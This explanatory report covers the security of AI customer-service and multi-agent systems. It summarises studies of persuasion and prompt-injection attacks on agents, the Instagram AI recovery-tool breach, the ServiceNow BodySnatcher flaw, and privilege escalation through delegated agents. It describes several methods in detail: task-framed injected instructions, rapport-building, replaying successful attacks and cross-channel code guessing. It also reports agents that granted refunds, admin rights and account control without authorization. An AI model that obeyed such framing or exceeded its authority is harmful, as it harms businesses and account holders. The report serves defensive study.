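Most surprisingly, the agent broke the policy in 34 of 80 runs when the customer made a plain request, with no planned trick. Emotional appeals added six runs to that, and false premises added 22. Nakash and colleagues also removed parts of CRAFT one at a time. Without the part that planned the deception, its success rate fell from 70% to 46.6%, close to the rate for the plain request. Without the part that kept inconvenient facts out of the conversation, it fell only to 67.5%.

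Agents followed a simpler rule more reliably. In 30 retail tasks, the agent only had to authenticate the customer before doing anything sensitive. Against the same attacker, GPT-4o broke this rule in 2.5% of single tries and Qwen2.5, an open model, in 31.7%. All these models are now old, the samples are small, and few real customers would have as much information about a company's internal policy as CRAFT had.

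Hashemi Rad and colleagues removed that last advantage by using simulated customers who could not see the policy or the agent's tools. These customers pursued 17 kinds of forbidden outcome in a retail system, changing tactics as the agent resisted. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 28% of attacks and Mistral-Large-3 in 48%, with four other models in between. These rates are higher than the rates of unauthorized actions, because an agent also failed if it resisted the attack but then didn't provide the help the customer was entitled to.

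Their comparison of tactics agrees with Yao's. On average across the six models, customers without a prescribed strategy caused failures in 20.5% of attacks, and those who relied on logical argument did so in only slightly more, 21.0%. The rate rose to 39.3% for customers with a full story and a set of tactics to escalate through. Those tactics mix urgency and persistence with claims about a supervisor's approval or outdated records, so the experiment can't show which of them raised the rate.

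The failure rate rose again, to 56.3%, when the customer first completed an honest, unrelated errand in the same conversation. In one example, a customer makes a permitted request for somebody else to collect an order, then asks the agent to reissue a gift-card balance to a new email address, which isn't allowed. Arranging the collection gives no authority over the gift card, so the second request needed a per-action authorization check, which was missing. Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute the rise to rapport. Attacks of similar length without the errand succeeded less often, so conversation length doesn't explain the rise. Showing two of the models the full policy again just before the attack made no difference, so a forgotten policy doesn't explain it either.

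Banking agents show the same unevenness. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four models against fraudulent callers in 107 tasks, and the models handled between 49% and 65% of them safely. In the tasks built on urgency, sympathy and false authority, each model was safe in at least six cases out of nine. In the money-mule tasks, where the caller wants to move other people's money through an account, no model was safe in more than two out of nine. In some of these tasks, the transfer looks ordinary and is forbidden only because of something the caller said earlier. A model that allows such a transfer has failed to connect a rule with the evidence, and making it less agreeable wouldn't fix that.

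Pai and Xian also tested what happens when an agent has to find the relevant rule. Gemini 3.6 Flash was safe in 64.5% of tasks when it received the right policy documents, and in 51.0% when it had to find them in a collection of 698. The results are preliminary because each task ran once, another model did the grading, and an agent could fail by giving the wrong reason for a correct refusal.

### Instructions that look like part of the job

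In all these experiments, the attacker was the person in the conversation. With indirect injection, the customer can be honest, and the attack relies little on persuasion. *INFUSE* (2026) planted instructions in the files and tool outputs that agents read while working through 40 tasks. An average of 19.6% of attacked runs across the models ended in a compromise, and no model refused in more than 1% of runs. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as prerequisites of the task and carried them out alongside the requested work. GPT-5 still finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so the user would often have seen a completed job and no sign of trouble.

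In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) tested planted text that asked for the same unauthorized action in two ways, once crudely and once as a step needed to complete the user's task. Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7% of trials with the crude version and 45.9% with the other, while GLM-4.7's rate rose from 28.3% to 100%. These figures include attempts that were then blocked. The task framing had the opposite effect on Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, when the test was in Spanish, possibly because of how the test ran that model.

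The same paper summarises a sweep of 27 models with text framed as part of the task. Twelve low-cost models, of the sort a company might choose for a high volume of chats, had a mean attempt rate of 0.603. Fifteen flagship models had a mean of 0.189. The averages hide a wide spread:

| Model | Group | Attempt rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Low-cost | 1.000 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Low-cost | 1.000 |
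| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Low-cost | 0.980 |
| GLM-5.2 | Flagship | 0.087 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | Flagship | 0.000 |

Some flagship models also had high rates, so a model's price is a poor guide to its safety. The sweep tested only indirect injection, so it doesn't show how the same models would respond to a customer who pleads or lies to them directly. It also counted attempts rather than breaches, since the test system blocked every real effect, as a well-built shop's system might. The summary gives no confidence intervals for the two averages, and all the data come from one researcher.

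### How a small rate grows

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attacker makes 200 independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, and the expected number of successes is about four. A model that resists 98% of attacks is therefore weak protection for a refund tool that anyone with an account can try to misuse 200 times.

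Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the shop's risk. For example, some kinds of request may be much easier to get through than others. Suppose the 2% is an average over 50 kinds, of which one always works and 49 never do. An attacker who picks one kind at random and repeats it 200 times has a 2% chance of success, not 98%, while one who tries each kind once is certain to succeed within 50 attempts.

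Published figures show that repeated attempts succeed less often than they would if each were independent. In the airline test, four independent tries at 42.5% would have given at least one success 89% of the time, but Nakash and colleagues measured 60%. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports a longer series from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which gives the model's test results. A single injection attempt against an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 independent attempts, success would have been practically certain, but the measured rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Repetition also helped little when Yao and colleagues sent third and fourth messages to reviewers that had already resisted a false claim, which produced one approval in 782 calls.

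The formula understates the risk when the attacker learns from earlier attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes an experiment in which one language model attacked another for up to 15 rounds, and the target had no memory of earlier rounds. Depending on the target, between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded in the first round, and between 7.9% and 16.8% succeeded within 15. Independent attempts with about a 1% chance of success each could produce similar results, but a separate control gives stronger evidence of learning. The attacker won 13 of 36 contests when it had a record of its earlier attempts and the replies, and none of 36 without that record.

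An attacker can also reuse a successful attack. Jain and colleagues replayed sequences of messages that had worked once, and the sequences worked again in 67% of trials on the same model and 12% on a different model. After the first wrong refund, the next attempt's chance of success may therefore be closer to two in three than one in 50. The shop can break the pattern by counting failed attempts on each account and stopping the conversation. A model with no memory of earlier chats can't do this check itself.

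Remembering an earlier attack seems to make a model warier, while remembering a legitimate request it fulfilled seems to make it easier to fool. In one of Jain's experiments, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of contests when the target kept the whole conversation, down from 57.4% when it started fresh each time. Hashemi Rad and colleagues found that memory made attacks more successful when they followed a legitimate request.

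### Whether better models are enough

People who expect better models to solve the problem can cite falling attack success rates. VentureBeat compared several models using Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, attacks on a browser agent succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 dropped to 0.5%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones in OpenAI's tests.

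Progress against prompt injection has been uneven. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's external prompt-injection benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes the model and its safeguards as having become less effective at blocking such attacks. Both can be true, because Anthropic's own card placed Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use tests. Attackers are improving too. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, that succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

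Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, so that the company's instructions outrank the customer's, and the customer's outrank text from a tool. After OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini this way, its score on conflicts between developer and user rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Its score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40, which may mean that people still like a firmer model less. Telling a model about the ranking without training it works less well. Nakash and colleagues stated in the prompt that the policy outranks the customer, but CRAFT's attacks still succeeded. Repeating the relevant parts of the policy before every reply helped more, but the attacker's success rate still passed 80% within four tries.

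A ranking of instructions addresses text that gives orders. A customer who says that a receipt is attached isn't giving an order, so the ranking has nothing to settle. Models need to rank facts by source as well, and instructions to do so have had mixed results:

- Yao and colleagues added a statement that everything the customer writes is unverified. Three of the four smaller model families then approved at most 5.2% of false claims sent after a denial. Seed-2.0-Mini still approved 41% or 59%, depending on the setting.
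- The same statement failed for one DeepSeek setting when the reviewer had just promised to consider more information. Approvals there stood at 45.3%.
- Jain and colleagues told models to prefer the original task over later additions that contradicted it. Successful attacks in two scenarios built on false authority fell from 23 in 90 to none, while attacks that extracted a secret stayed at 18 in 45.

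The difference between orders and claims may explain why GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate varies so much between tests. OpenAI measured a failure rate of about 0.05% against direct attempts to override the model's instructions. In Hashemi Rad's tests, where the model acted as a retail agent and customers mostly made false claims, it failed in 36% of attacks. That figure includes cases where it withheld help, but the difference is large enough that a low injection failure rate is a poor predictor of how a model will treat a lying customer.

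The strongest evidence for optimism comes from Yao and colleagues, who found that GPT-6.1-Sol, a frontier model, approved none of the ineligible requests in any condition they ran. The model had helped select those requests, which slightly biases the result in its favor, and it saw each one only once per condition. Zero approvals in 108 cases is still compatible with a true approval rate of up to 2.7%. At that rate, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, so the test is too small to show that the model could guard a refund tool alone.

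The opposing view is that a component open to persuasion should never decide authorization, however good it is. Stack Overflow's essay holds that a more capable model in the workflow behind the Instagram breach would have handed over the same accounts "with better grammar". The essay is right when the model lacks a fact the decision depends on. The shop's refund agent, for example, can't see whose login started the conversation, and training can't supply that information. But the essay's prediction is too pessimistic for models that are given the rule and the records, as GPT-6.1-Sol and the best flagships in the sweep show. Even so, the developers don't rely on training alone. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's guidance of March 2026 is to design systems so that a successful manipulation can do only limited damage.

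Moving decisions out of the model has limits too. Hashemi Rad and colleagues gave their six retail agents fixed checks written in ordinary code, and the average failure rate fell only from 39.3% to 30.9%. The checks read the database and the proposed values, so they could miss a violation that was visible only in the conversation. They also couldn't provide legitimate help that the agent had failed to give. Code can decide every time whether a customer owns an order, because ownership is recorded, but deciding whether an upset customer deserves a £10 goodwill credit takes judgment. A model that is harder to persuade still saves the shop money on decisions like that.

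## When the assistant acts for someone who is not the account holder

A refund agent can block strangers by checking that the logged-in customer owns the order, but this check won't stop an attacker who has taken over the owner's account. The shop's records will show the attacker's refund as one the customer requested.

Some people who ask for help cannot log in, because they have forgotten their password or a thief has changed it. Companies have begun to let assistants serve these people too. The company has not yet verified who they are, and they are usually asking for control of an account, so a mistake can do far more harm than one wrongly issued refund.

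### The Instagram breach

Meta previewed an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram in December 2025. The announcement, *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), also reported that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the US and Canada that year.

In March 2026, Meta launched the assistant in every country where its AI was available in the Facebook and Instagram apps (Meta, 2026). It would typically respond in under five seconds, and it could take actions such as resetting passwords as well as answer questions. These actions were available on Facebook first, with Instagram to follow "in the future", but Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people locked out of either service, starting with select cases in the US and Canada. On its product page, Meta listed changing a user's contact information among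 the "Solutions, not just suggestions" it advertised.

Strangers soon used an AI recovery tool to take over Instagram accounts. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May. The news site 404 Media broke the story on 1 June in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. The stolen accounts included those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. According to Krebs on Security (2026), attackers defaced two of them with pro-Iranian images and said they had also taken short usernames together worth more than half a million dollars on resale.

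The start and end dates are both uncertain. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, cites 404 Media's finding that the flaw was several months old according to Telegram messages, whereas Meta's filing allows for about six weeks. A Meta spokesperson said at the start of June that the company had resolved the problem, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that attacks continued after that. Some victims of these reported later attacks may have lost their accounts earlier and only just noticed.

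Meta told Maine that the breach had affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in the state. That averages about 460 accounts a day over the 44 days between the two dates in the filing. Meta counted people whose password had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account a hacker had probably entered. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, treats the figure as a minimum. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains that the true number could be smaller, because some of the resets may have come from the real owners.

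Meta could not reliably tell an owner's reset from a thief's, even afterwards. Checking each request against the address on file would have blocked the thief and left a record of which requests matched. The count can also be too low, because it leaves out anyone whose password a stranger reset but whose account the stranger then failed to enter.

An intruder could have read direct messages, dates of birth and phone numbers, and reached linked accounts. Meta did not know what information, if any, the intruders had viewed. *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company disabled the tool and the faulty code, cancelled all outstanding reset links, and made affected users prove their identity again before they could get back in. Meta also began reviewing similar recovery systems across its platforms. The formal notices to users are dated 19 June,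 although Instagram had started sending password alerts in the first days of the month.

### Who or what failed

In the press account, attackers asked the assistant to attach a new email address to somebody else's account, and it complied. Krebs on Security describes a video in which the assistant then sends the new address a one-time code that allows a password reset.

Meta, however, told Maine's attorney general that the tool, which it calls High Touch Support, "worked properly and functioned as intended". It attributed the fault to "a separate code path", which should have compared the address the requester gave with the address on the account. The comparison didn't work, so the system sent the reset link to an address that had never belonged to the account instead of rejecting the request.

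The two accounts agree on the result but give the language model very different parts in it:

| | The assistant decided | A separate code path failed |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant did | Agreed to a change it should have refused | Passed on a request, as designed |
| Missing check | Any proof of ownership before the change | A comparison with the address on file |
| Would a firmer model have helped? | Yes, though it might still have agreed sometimes | Only if it could see the address on file |
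| Repair | Take the decision away from the model | Make the comparison work |

The videos can't establish whether the model was persuaded or a comparison was missing, because they show only the conversation and not the programs behind it. An assistant can write the same reply whether it approves a request or merely forwards it. A count of failed requests would be more useful, because a persuadable model would probably have turned some attackers down, while a missing comparison would have let nearly all of them through.

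Both sides also benefit from their version. Attackers look clever if a famous company's AI obeyed them, and Meta, which is promoting the assistant, has a reason to blame an ordinary bug. But Meta's planned repair fits its explanation. The company said it would fix the address check at the entry point to Instagram's recovery system before relaunching the tool, and it announced no change to the model.

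If Meta is right, the breach has little to do with the model's agreeableness. A web form without AI would have sent the same links if it had used the same faulty code. That would also support the Stack Overflow essay's prediction that a more capable model would have handed over the same accounts. Meta's design followed the usual advice by leaving the decision to ordinary software outside the model, but that software didn't make the check.

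"Functioned as intended" is not much of a defence, because somebody at Meta intended the assistant to accept an address from a person it had not identified and pass it to a system that could hand over control of the account. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help and as easy to trick as human support staff. Simon Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", thought the case hardly counted as one. He blamed the decision to connect a support bot to a system where a single request could take over an account, and that criticism applies under either explanation of the model's role.

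The comparison Meta describes wouldn't be enough for every customer, either. If reset links may only go to the address on file, the tool can look it up instead of asking for it. But some owners have lost access to their old inbox and need to supply a new address. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security lists relinking a lost email address among the assistant's tasks, and Meta's product page offered changes of contact information. For these owners the comparison always fails, because the new address doesn't match the one on file, so the company needs some other proof that they own the account.

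### The conflict over two-factor authentication

Two-factor authentication asks for a second proof at login, such as a code from the owner's phone, so a stolen password is not enough. The reports disagree on whether it stopped the attackers:

- Meta told Maine that an intruder could log in after the reset only if the owner had not turned it on.
- Krebs on Security reported that the hackers who released the video said their method failed against any account that used it.
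- The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that the attackers bypassed it entirely.
- Tangermann wrote that changing the email address let the attackers complete it.

Meta and the hackers are the more reliable sources because they had first-hand knowledge, and the hackers had more reason to exaggerate what their method could do than to understate it. Two-factor authentication therefore probably held in most cases. Meta's figure of 20,225 can't confirm this, because it includes only accounts without two-factor authentication and would leave out any protected accounts that attackers did get into.

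The one-time code may explain some of the confusion, because it looks like the second factors that some services send by email. But the assistant sent it to an address the attacker had supplied, so entering it proved only that the attacker could read mail at that address. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* adds that attackers succeeded even when they triggered Instagram's enhanced security, which may have been yet another check.

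Where the second factor was turned on, it kept the stranger out because it was part of the login system and didn't rely on the recovery tool's result. It did not stop the password reset, though, so the owner could still find that their old password no longer worked.

### Whether the assistant was a confused deputy

SecurityWeek's *Meta AI Hands Over High-Profile Instagram Accounts to Hackers* called the breach a classic confused deputy. Malwarebytes used the same term and said the assistant appeared to have permission to change accounts but no way to verify that it was talking to the owner.

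As with other cases of mistaken identity, the label fits Gallo's definition but not the stricter one from Siu and colleagues.

The label "confused deputy" is a poor guide to the repair here. Hardy's remedy was to let a deputy use the requester's authority instead of its own, but someone who can't log in has no usable authority over the account. A recovery tool that followed this advice would refuse owners and thieves alike. It has to act on its own authority, so the only safeguard is to check whom it acts for. The Instagram tool lacked authentication, and narrower permissions would not have made up for that, because a tool that could only send reset links could still have sent all 20,225 of them to the wrong people.

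### BodySnatcher

In an earlier flaw in ServiceNow's business platform, the failure to identify someone is easier to distinguish from the harm an agent can then do. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found the flaw in October 2025 and named it BodySnatcher. It let an outsider with no account pose as any employee of a company that used the affected software, and then have an AI agent do administrative work in that employee's name.

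ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, matches each message to a workflow that a developer wrote in advance, such as filing a support ticket. Employees can reach it from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow, so the platform has to establish which outside program is sending a message and which employee is using that program.

When ServiceNow added AI agents, it also shipped new connections for reaching them. They handled both questions badly:

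1. To identify the program, the connections used a fixed secret that worked like a password. Every ServiceNow customer received the same one, so anybody who learned it could contact any company where the connections were active. A separate secret for each customer was missing.
2. To identify the employee, the connections accepted an email address and linked the sender to whichever account used it. Proof that the sender controlled that account was missing.

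Neither fault depended on a language model, and programmers have been making both kinds of mistake for decades. AppOmni rated the risk from the two alone as "relatively minimal". An attacker could write to a company's support staff under an administrator's name and hope that someone acted on the request, but the staff's replies went to a preset address that the attacker did not control. The old chatbot's fixed workflows offered little else to exploit.

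ServiceNow's software came with ready-made example agents. One of them, the Record Management agent, could create records in any table of a customer's database. Costello used it to create a new user and make that user an administrator, which gave the new account full access to the platform.

The attacker also didn't need to see the agent's replies. A person who gets an odd request may reply with a question, and an attacker who can't read the question can't answer it. An agent given a whole task can use the result of each step in the next without the attacker seeing any of them. Requiring approval gave no protection in AppOmni's demonstration, because the attacker authorized the new administrator role under the same false identity.

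Companies could be exposed even if they had never used the agent. An agent that was switched on but not deployed would still run if the caller had the necessary permissions, although AppOmni writes that people generally believed an agent could run only where it had been deployed to a suitable channel. An inventory of the agents that employees used would have missed an agent in this state.

The attack required both an authentication fault and a powerful agent. The fault let a stranger impersonate an administrator, so the agent acted on the administrator's permissions. Without a powerful agent, the impersonator could have done little beyond sending misleading messages.

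BodySnatcher is also an example of mistaken identity without a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's official record, describes an outsider performing the operations that "the impersonated user is entitled to perform". The agent checked the administrator's permissions, as Hardy would have wanted, and would have acted correctly if the requester had really been the administrator.

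The same record rates the flaw at 9.3 out of 10 and files it under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a category that fits the agent's excessive power better than the impersonation. ServiceNow addressed both problems within a week of receiving AppOmni's report on 23 October 2025, by replacing the shared secret and removing the Record Management agent. The details became public in January 2026. *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* (Willing, 2026) quotes ServiceNow as saying it was unaware of any attack on its customers that used the flaw.

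BodySnatcher is good evidence that agents amplify older faults, because AppOmni considered the same faults minor without an agent. AppOmni also called it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability anyone had found, but the company sells protection for ServiceNow's agents and so has a reason to stress the AI. Willing points out that the attack needed no clever prompt injection.

Even a strong check such as two-factor authentication protects only the routes that pass through it. Many ServiceNow customers require a second factor at login, but it gave them no protection in this case because the attacker could command the agent without logging in. On Instagram, by contrast, the thief still had to go through the login page, where the second factor was required.

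Costello therefore recommends requiring a second factor when the platform links an outside sender to an employee's account. This would have stopped BodySnatcher before any agent ran. He warns that changing the setting to require a second factor is not enough, because the linking script must also contain the code to carry out the check. Without that code, the platform links the account without proof, even if company policy and the setting both require it. The warning applies equally to Meta.

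### Identity that changes from one component to the next

Some support systems verify a user correctly but then lose track of whom they verified, whereas Meta's and ServiceNow's systems accepted a false identity from the start. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes several examples from the work of Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounties, programmes in which businesses pay outsiders who find and report security flaws. His tests of customer-service agents earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends.

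An email to a support agent may pass through one program that checks the sender, another that looks up the customer's account and a third that sends the reply. In some of the systems De Ceukelaire tested, these programs read different identities from the same message. The mail check passed because the attacker had sent the message from their own address. The account lookup then opened the victim's record, and the reply with the victim's data went to the attacker.

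A related fault occurred when a mail system and the server behind the agent interpreted the same address differently. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire note that neither program was technically wrong. Each followed its own rules, so testing them separately would probably not have revealed the fault.

This is much closer to Hardy's compiler than the Instagram breach is. The system had correctly identified the attacker, but the back end used its own access to every profile to fetch someone else's. Nothing checked whether the verified sender owned the account being opened. A system can avoid this failure by establishing the customer's identity once and passing it to every component, so that none has to infer it again from the customer's text. Carrying that identity safely to the tools is a separate problem.

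Email authentication can show that a message came from the customer's mail system, but not that the customer decided to send it. This hardly matters for a question about opening hours, but before transferring money, the company needs the customer's own confirmation in addition to an authenticated email.

### Different proof in different channels

A business may verify the same customer differently depending on how they make contact. One assistant that De Ceukelaire tested emailed the account owner a code before it would change a phone number, and it limited guesses at the code. If a support system counts attempts only in chat, an attacker who runs out can start again by phone.

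Phone systems often require less proof of identity. Some identify callers by the number the call appears to come from, which a caller can fake. Others require a booking reference, a postcode or the last four digits of a US Social Security number. In one case, De Ceukelaire took over an account by guessing the four digits.

The limit on guesses matters as much as the question. The last four digits of a Social Security number have 10,000 possible combinations, so three guesses have a 0.03% chance of success. But the number doesn't change between calls. If the system allows three guesses per call and any number of calls, an attacker who never repeats a guess has a 30% chance of success after 1,000 calls and is certain to succeed eventually. With a random six-digit code that changes every call, and the same limit of three guesses, the attacker's chance after 1,000 calls is about 0.3%.

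The missing check is a count of failed verification attempts for each account across all channels. If chat, email and phone have separate counts, an attacker gets three sets of attempts. If the count is tied to something the requester can vary, such as how they write an address, they may get many more. Strengthening only one channel also does little good, because an attacker can choose whichever channel requires the weakest proof.

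Ayoub and De Ceukelaire don't name the businesses or report how many agents resisted, so their article can't show how common these faults are. It describes successful attacks, as accounts of bug bounties usually do. Still, the payments suggest that several companies considered the flaws real.

### What proof of identity must establish

Before an assistant changes an account, the company needs evidence that connects this requester to that account. Much of what support systems accept as evidence proves something else:

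| Evidence | What it shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A username or email address | The requester knows it | Whether they own the account |
| A code sent to an address they just supplied | They can read that inbox | Whether the inbox has any link to the account |
| The number a call appears to come from | The network displayed that number | Whether the call came from that phone |
| A code sent to the address on file | They can read the owner's inbox | Whether somebody has broken into the inbox |
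| A code from a device the owner registered earlier | They have the device | Whether the owner still has it |

A code sent to an address on file and a trusted device are useful evidence because each was linked to the account before the conversation began. The company chose where to send the code or which device to trust from its own records, and the requester couldn't influence the choice. No evidence is perfect, so the proof required should also fit the action. A customer who wants to know a delivery date might need only a login, but a change to the recovery address should require the strongest proof the company has, because a thief whose address is on file can pass every later check that depends on it.

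A conversation alone, however long, can't establish that the person chatting is the account holder. Suppose the owner of an account and an impostor send an assistant the same messages. If the assistant bases its decision only on those messages, it must treat both people alike, so it either helps the impostor or turns the owner away. A more capable model may resist persuasion better, but it faces the same choice, as does a human clerk who has only the transcript. In practice the two people would write differently, and a model might notice an odd phrase or suspicious hurry, but the impostor can try again with better wording.

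Details from the customer's past are weaker proof than they seem, because other people can learn or guess them. Text that looks like a company record can also be false. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an agent that made a $4,200 refund because an email seemed to contain the support team's earlier approval. The customer had written that approval, and the agent should have checked for it in the company's own records.

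An account owner can prove their identity in a chat by typing in a code from a registered device. The code counts as proof because of how the owner got it. A program that knows the correct code has to check what the customer typed and attach the result to the account. If the assistant decides whether the customer has passed, an attacker might get access by falsely claiming to have passed.

Owners who have lost access to both their inbox and their registered devices remain the hardest to help. The assistant cannot tell them from thieves, and strict rules will shut some of them out. Krebs on Security quotes a security blog's complaint that recovering a valuable Instagram account could take weeks, and 404 Media heard from victims who could not reach a human. A company could send a warning to the old address and wait several days before accepting a new one, which would give the real owner a chance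 to object. The delay is unpleasant for a locked-out owner, but the assistant cannot safely skip it.

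## When a weaker agent sets a stronger one in motion

Even when a shop has verified the customer, the refund agent deals only with the front-end agent. Separating the two agents protects the shop only if the refund agent sometimes refuses the front-end agent's requests.

### Why a colleague's request looks approved

Suppose an attacker has persuaded the front-end agent to request a refund on a stranger's order. The refund agent sees only the request, which looks like the legitimate ones the front end sends all day. It doesn't see the chat, where the pleading, the changing story and the front end's earlier refusals might have made a reader suspicious.

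The message also carries no proof of where it came from. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agent software can present one agent's task to the next as if a user had written it.

Training does little to make up for this. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models learn to rank instructions at fewer than five levels, and it is unclear whether they can handle instructions from the many sources an agent encounters. A request from another agent may have no rank of its own, in which case the software assigns it one, often the user's.

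*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that developers generally don't train models to question a sender's authority. This matters less in a simple chatbot, where the person typing is usually the person the model works for. In a chain of agents, it can mean that no agent checks whether a request is authorized. The front end passes on a refund request because refunds are the refund agent's job, and the refund agent pays because the request came from the front end. *Risks and Controls* therefore recommends that no agent treat another's output as proof of authorization.

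Hardy's compiler would have overwritten the billing file every time a user named it. A language model is less predictable, which Surapani and colleagues list as one of the differences between an agent and the classic deputy. The same request may succeed in one run and fail in the next, so researchers measure how often agents comply.

### A search agent that opens the front door

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smart lock to demonstrate the problem. In its scenario, a user installs a web browser from a third-party source, and the browser comes with a search agent whose only tool is Google search. The system already has a trusted agent that controls the locks, and every agent receives every message.

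The browser's supplier has hidden an instruction in the search agent's system prompt. When the user asks for an ordinary web search, the search agent first asks for the front door to be open, and the lock agent unlocks it. The front door is therefore within the search agent's reachable authority.

The supplier doesn't have to be malicious. Ji and colleagues got the same result with a benign search agent that read text planted in the material it retrieved. They also reproduced the attack on other multi-agent systems, including one where agents message each other individually, so the attack doesn't depend on broadcasting every message. These were proofs of concept, and the paper gives no success rates.

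The user has every right to open their own front door, so a check on the user's permissions would have let the lock agent proceed. Ji and colleagues use a definition that catches the fault anyway. For a request q, they write T_q for the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil it. An agent exceeds its privileges if it takes an action τ such that

τ ∉ T_q.

A web search doesn't require unlocking a door, so the lock agent's action is outside the set. But a request in plain language doesn't come with a list of the actions it needs. Ji and colleagues concede that T_q is often unknown in advance, and their defence, an access-control layer outside the models, relies on general rules instead.

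### Whether models trust agents more than people

An experiment from July 2025 suggests that models can be more willing to follow a harmful instruction when it comes from another agent. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models could be made to run a harmful program. Seventeen ran it when a user asked directly, and 15 when the instruction was in a planted document. All 18 ran it when another agent asked, including the three that had resisted the document.

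The 100% figure is less striking because Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if it complied even once in up to 18 trials. A model with a 20% chance of complying in each independent trial would have a 98% chance of counting as vulnerable after 18 trials. The setup also encouraged obedience, because the receiving agent's only job was to carry out what the calling agent sent. The experiment shows that a model can refuse an instruction in a document and still obey the same instruction from another agent. It doesn't show how much more often models obey instructions from agents than from documents, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

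In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what changes when a request passes through another agent. They wrote 30 harmful requests, such as one to transfer money to an attacker, and presented each to four small models in different ways. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model complied.

| Model | Blunt request | Same aim, worded as routine work | Steps from a planning agent, no label | Steps from a planning agent, labelled as approved |
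|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.9 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 35.6 | 50.0 | 41.1 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 64.4 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.8 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 8.9 |

Gemini complied four times as often with the approved steps as with the blunt request, GPT complied equally often with both, and Claude complied less often with the approved steps. The columns between these two show that several effects contributed, so the differences can't be attributed to delegation alone. Wording the request as routine work raised compliance in all four models. A front-end agent may reword an attacker's request in the same way when it summarizes a suspicious conversation as a tidy task. Liu and colleagues did the rewording themselves, however, so their test doesn't measure how often an agent would do it unprompted.

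The planning agent helped mainly when it refused. In one part of the experiment, GPT-4o-mini complied in 6.3% of runs after the planner had refused and in 78.6% after the planner had written out steps. Adding an agent that neither refuses nor checks anything may therefore leave a system worse off than it would be without one.

The approval label raised compliance by 11 percentage points for Gemini and 16 for DeepSeek, barely affected GPT, and lowered compliance by 17 points for Claude. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a separate test, the label's wording had a large effect. OpenAI's model complied in 60.0% of runs when told that the planner had approved the task, but in only 13.3% when told to evaluate the task independently. DeepSeek's rate fell from 60.0% to 23.3%.

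Liu and colleagues warn against blaming delegation itself, and their results support that warning. The absolute compliance rates are uncertain because a language model graded the answers, and other models counted fewer of the same answers as compliant. For a shop, changing the wording takes little effort and is worth doing, but it can't supply the missing customer identity.

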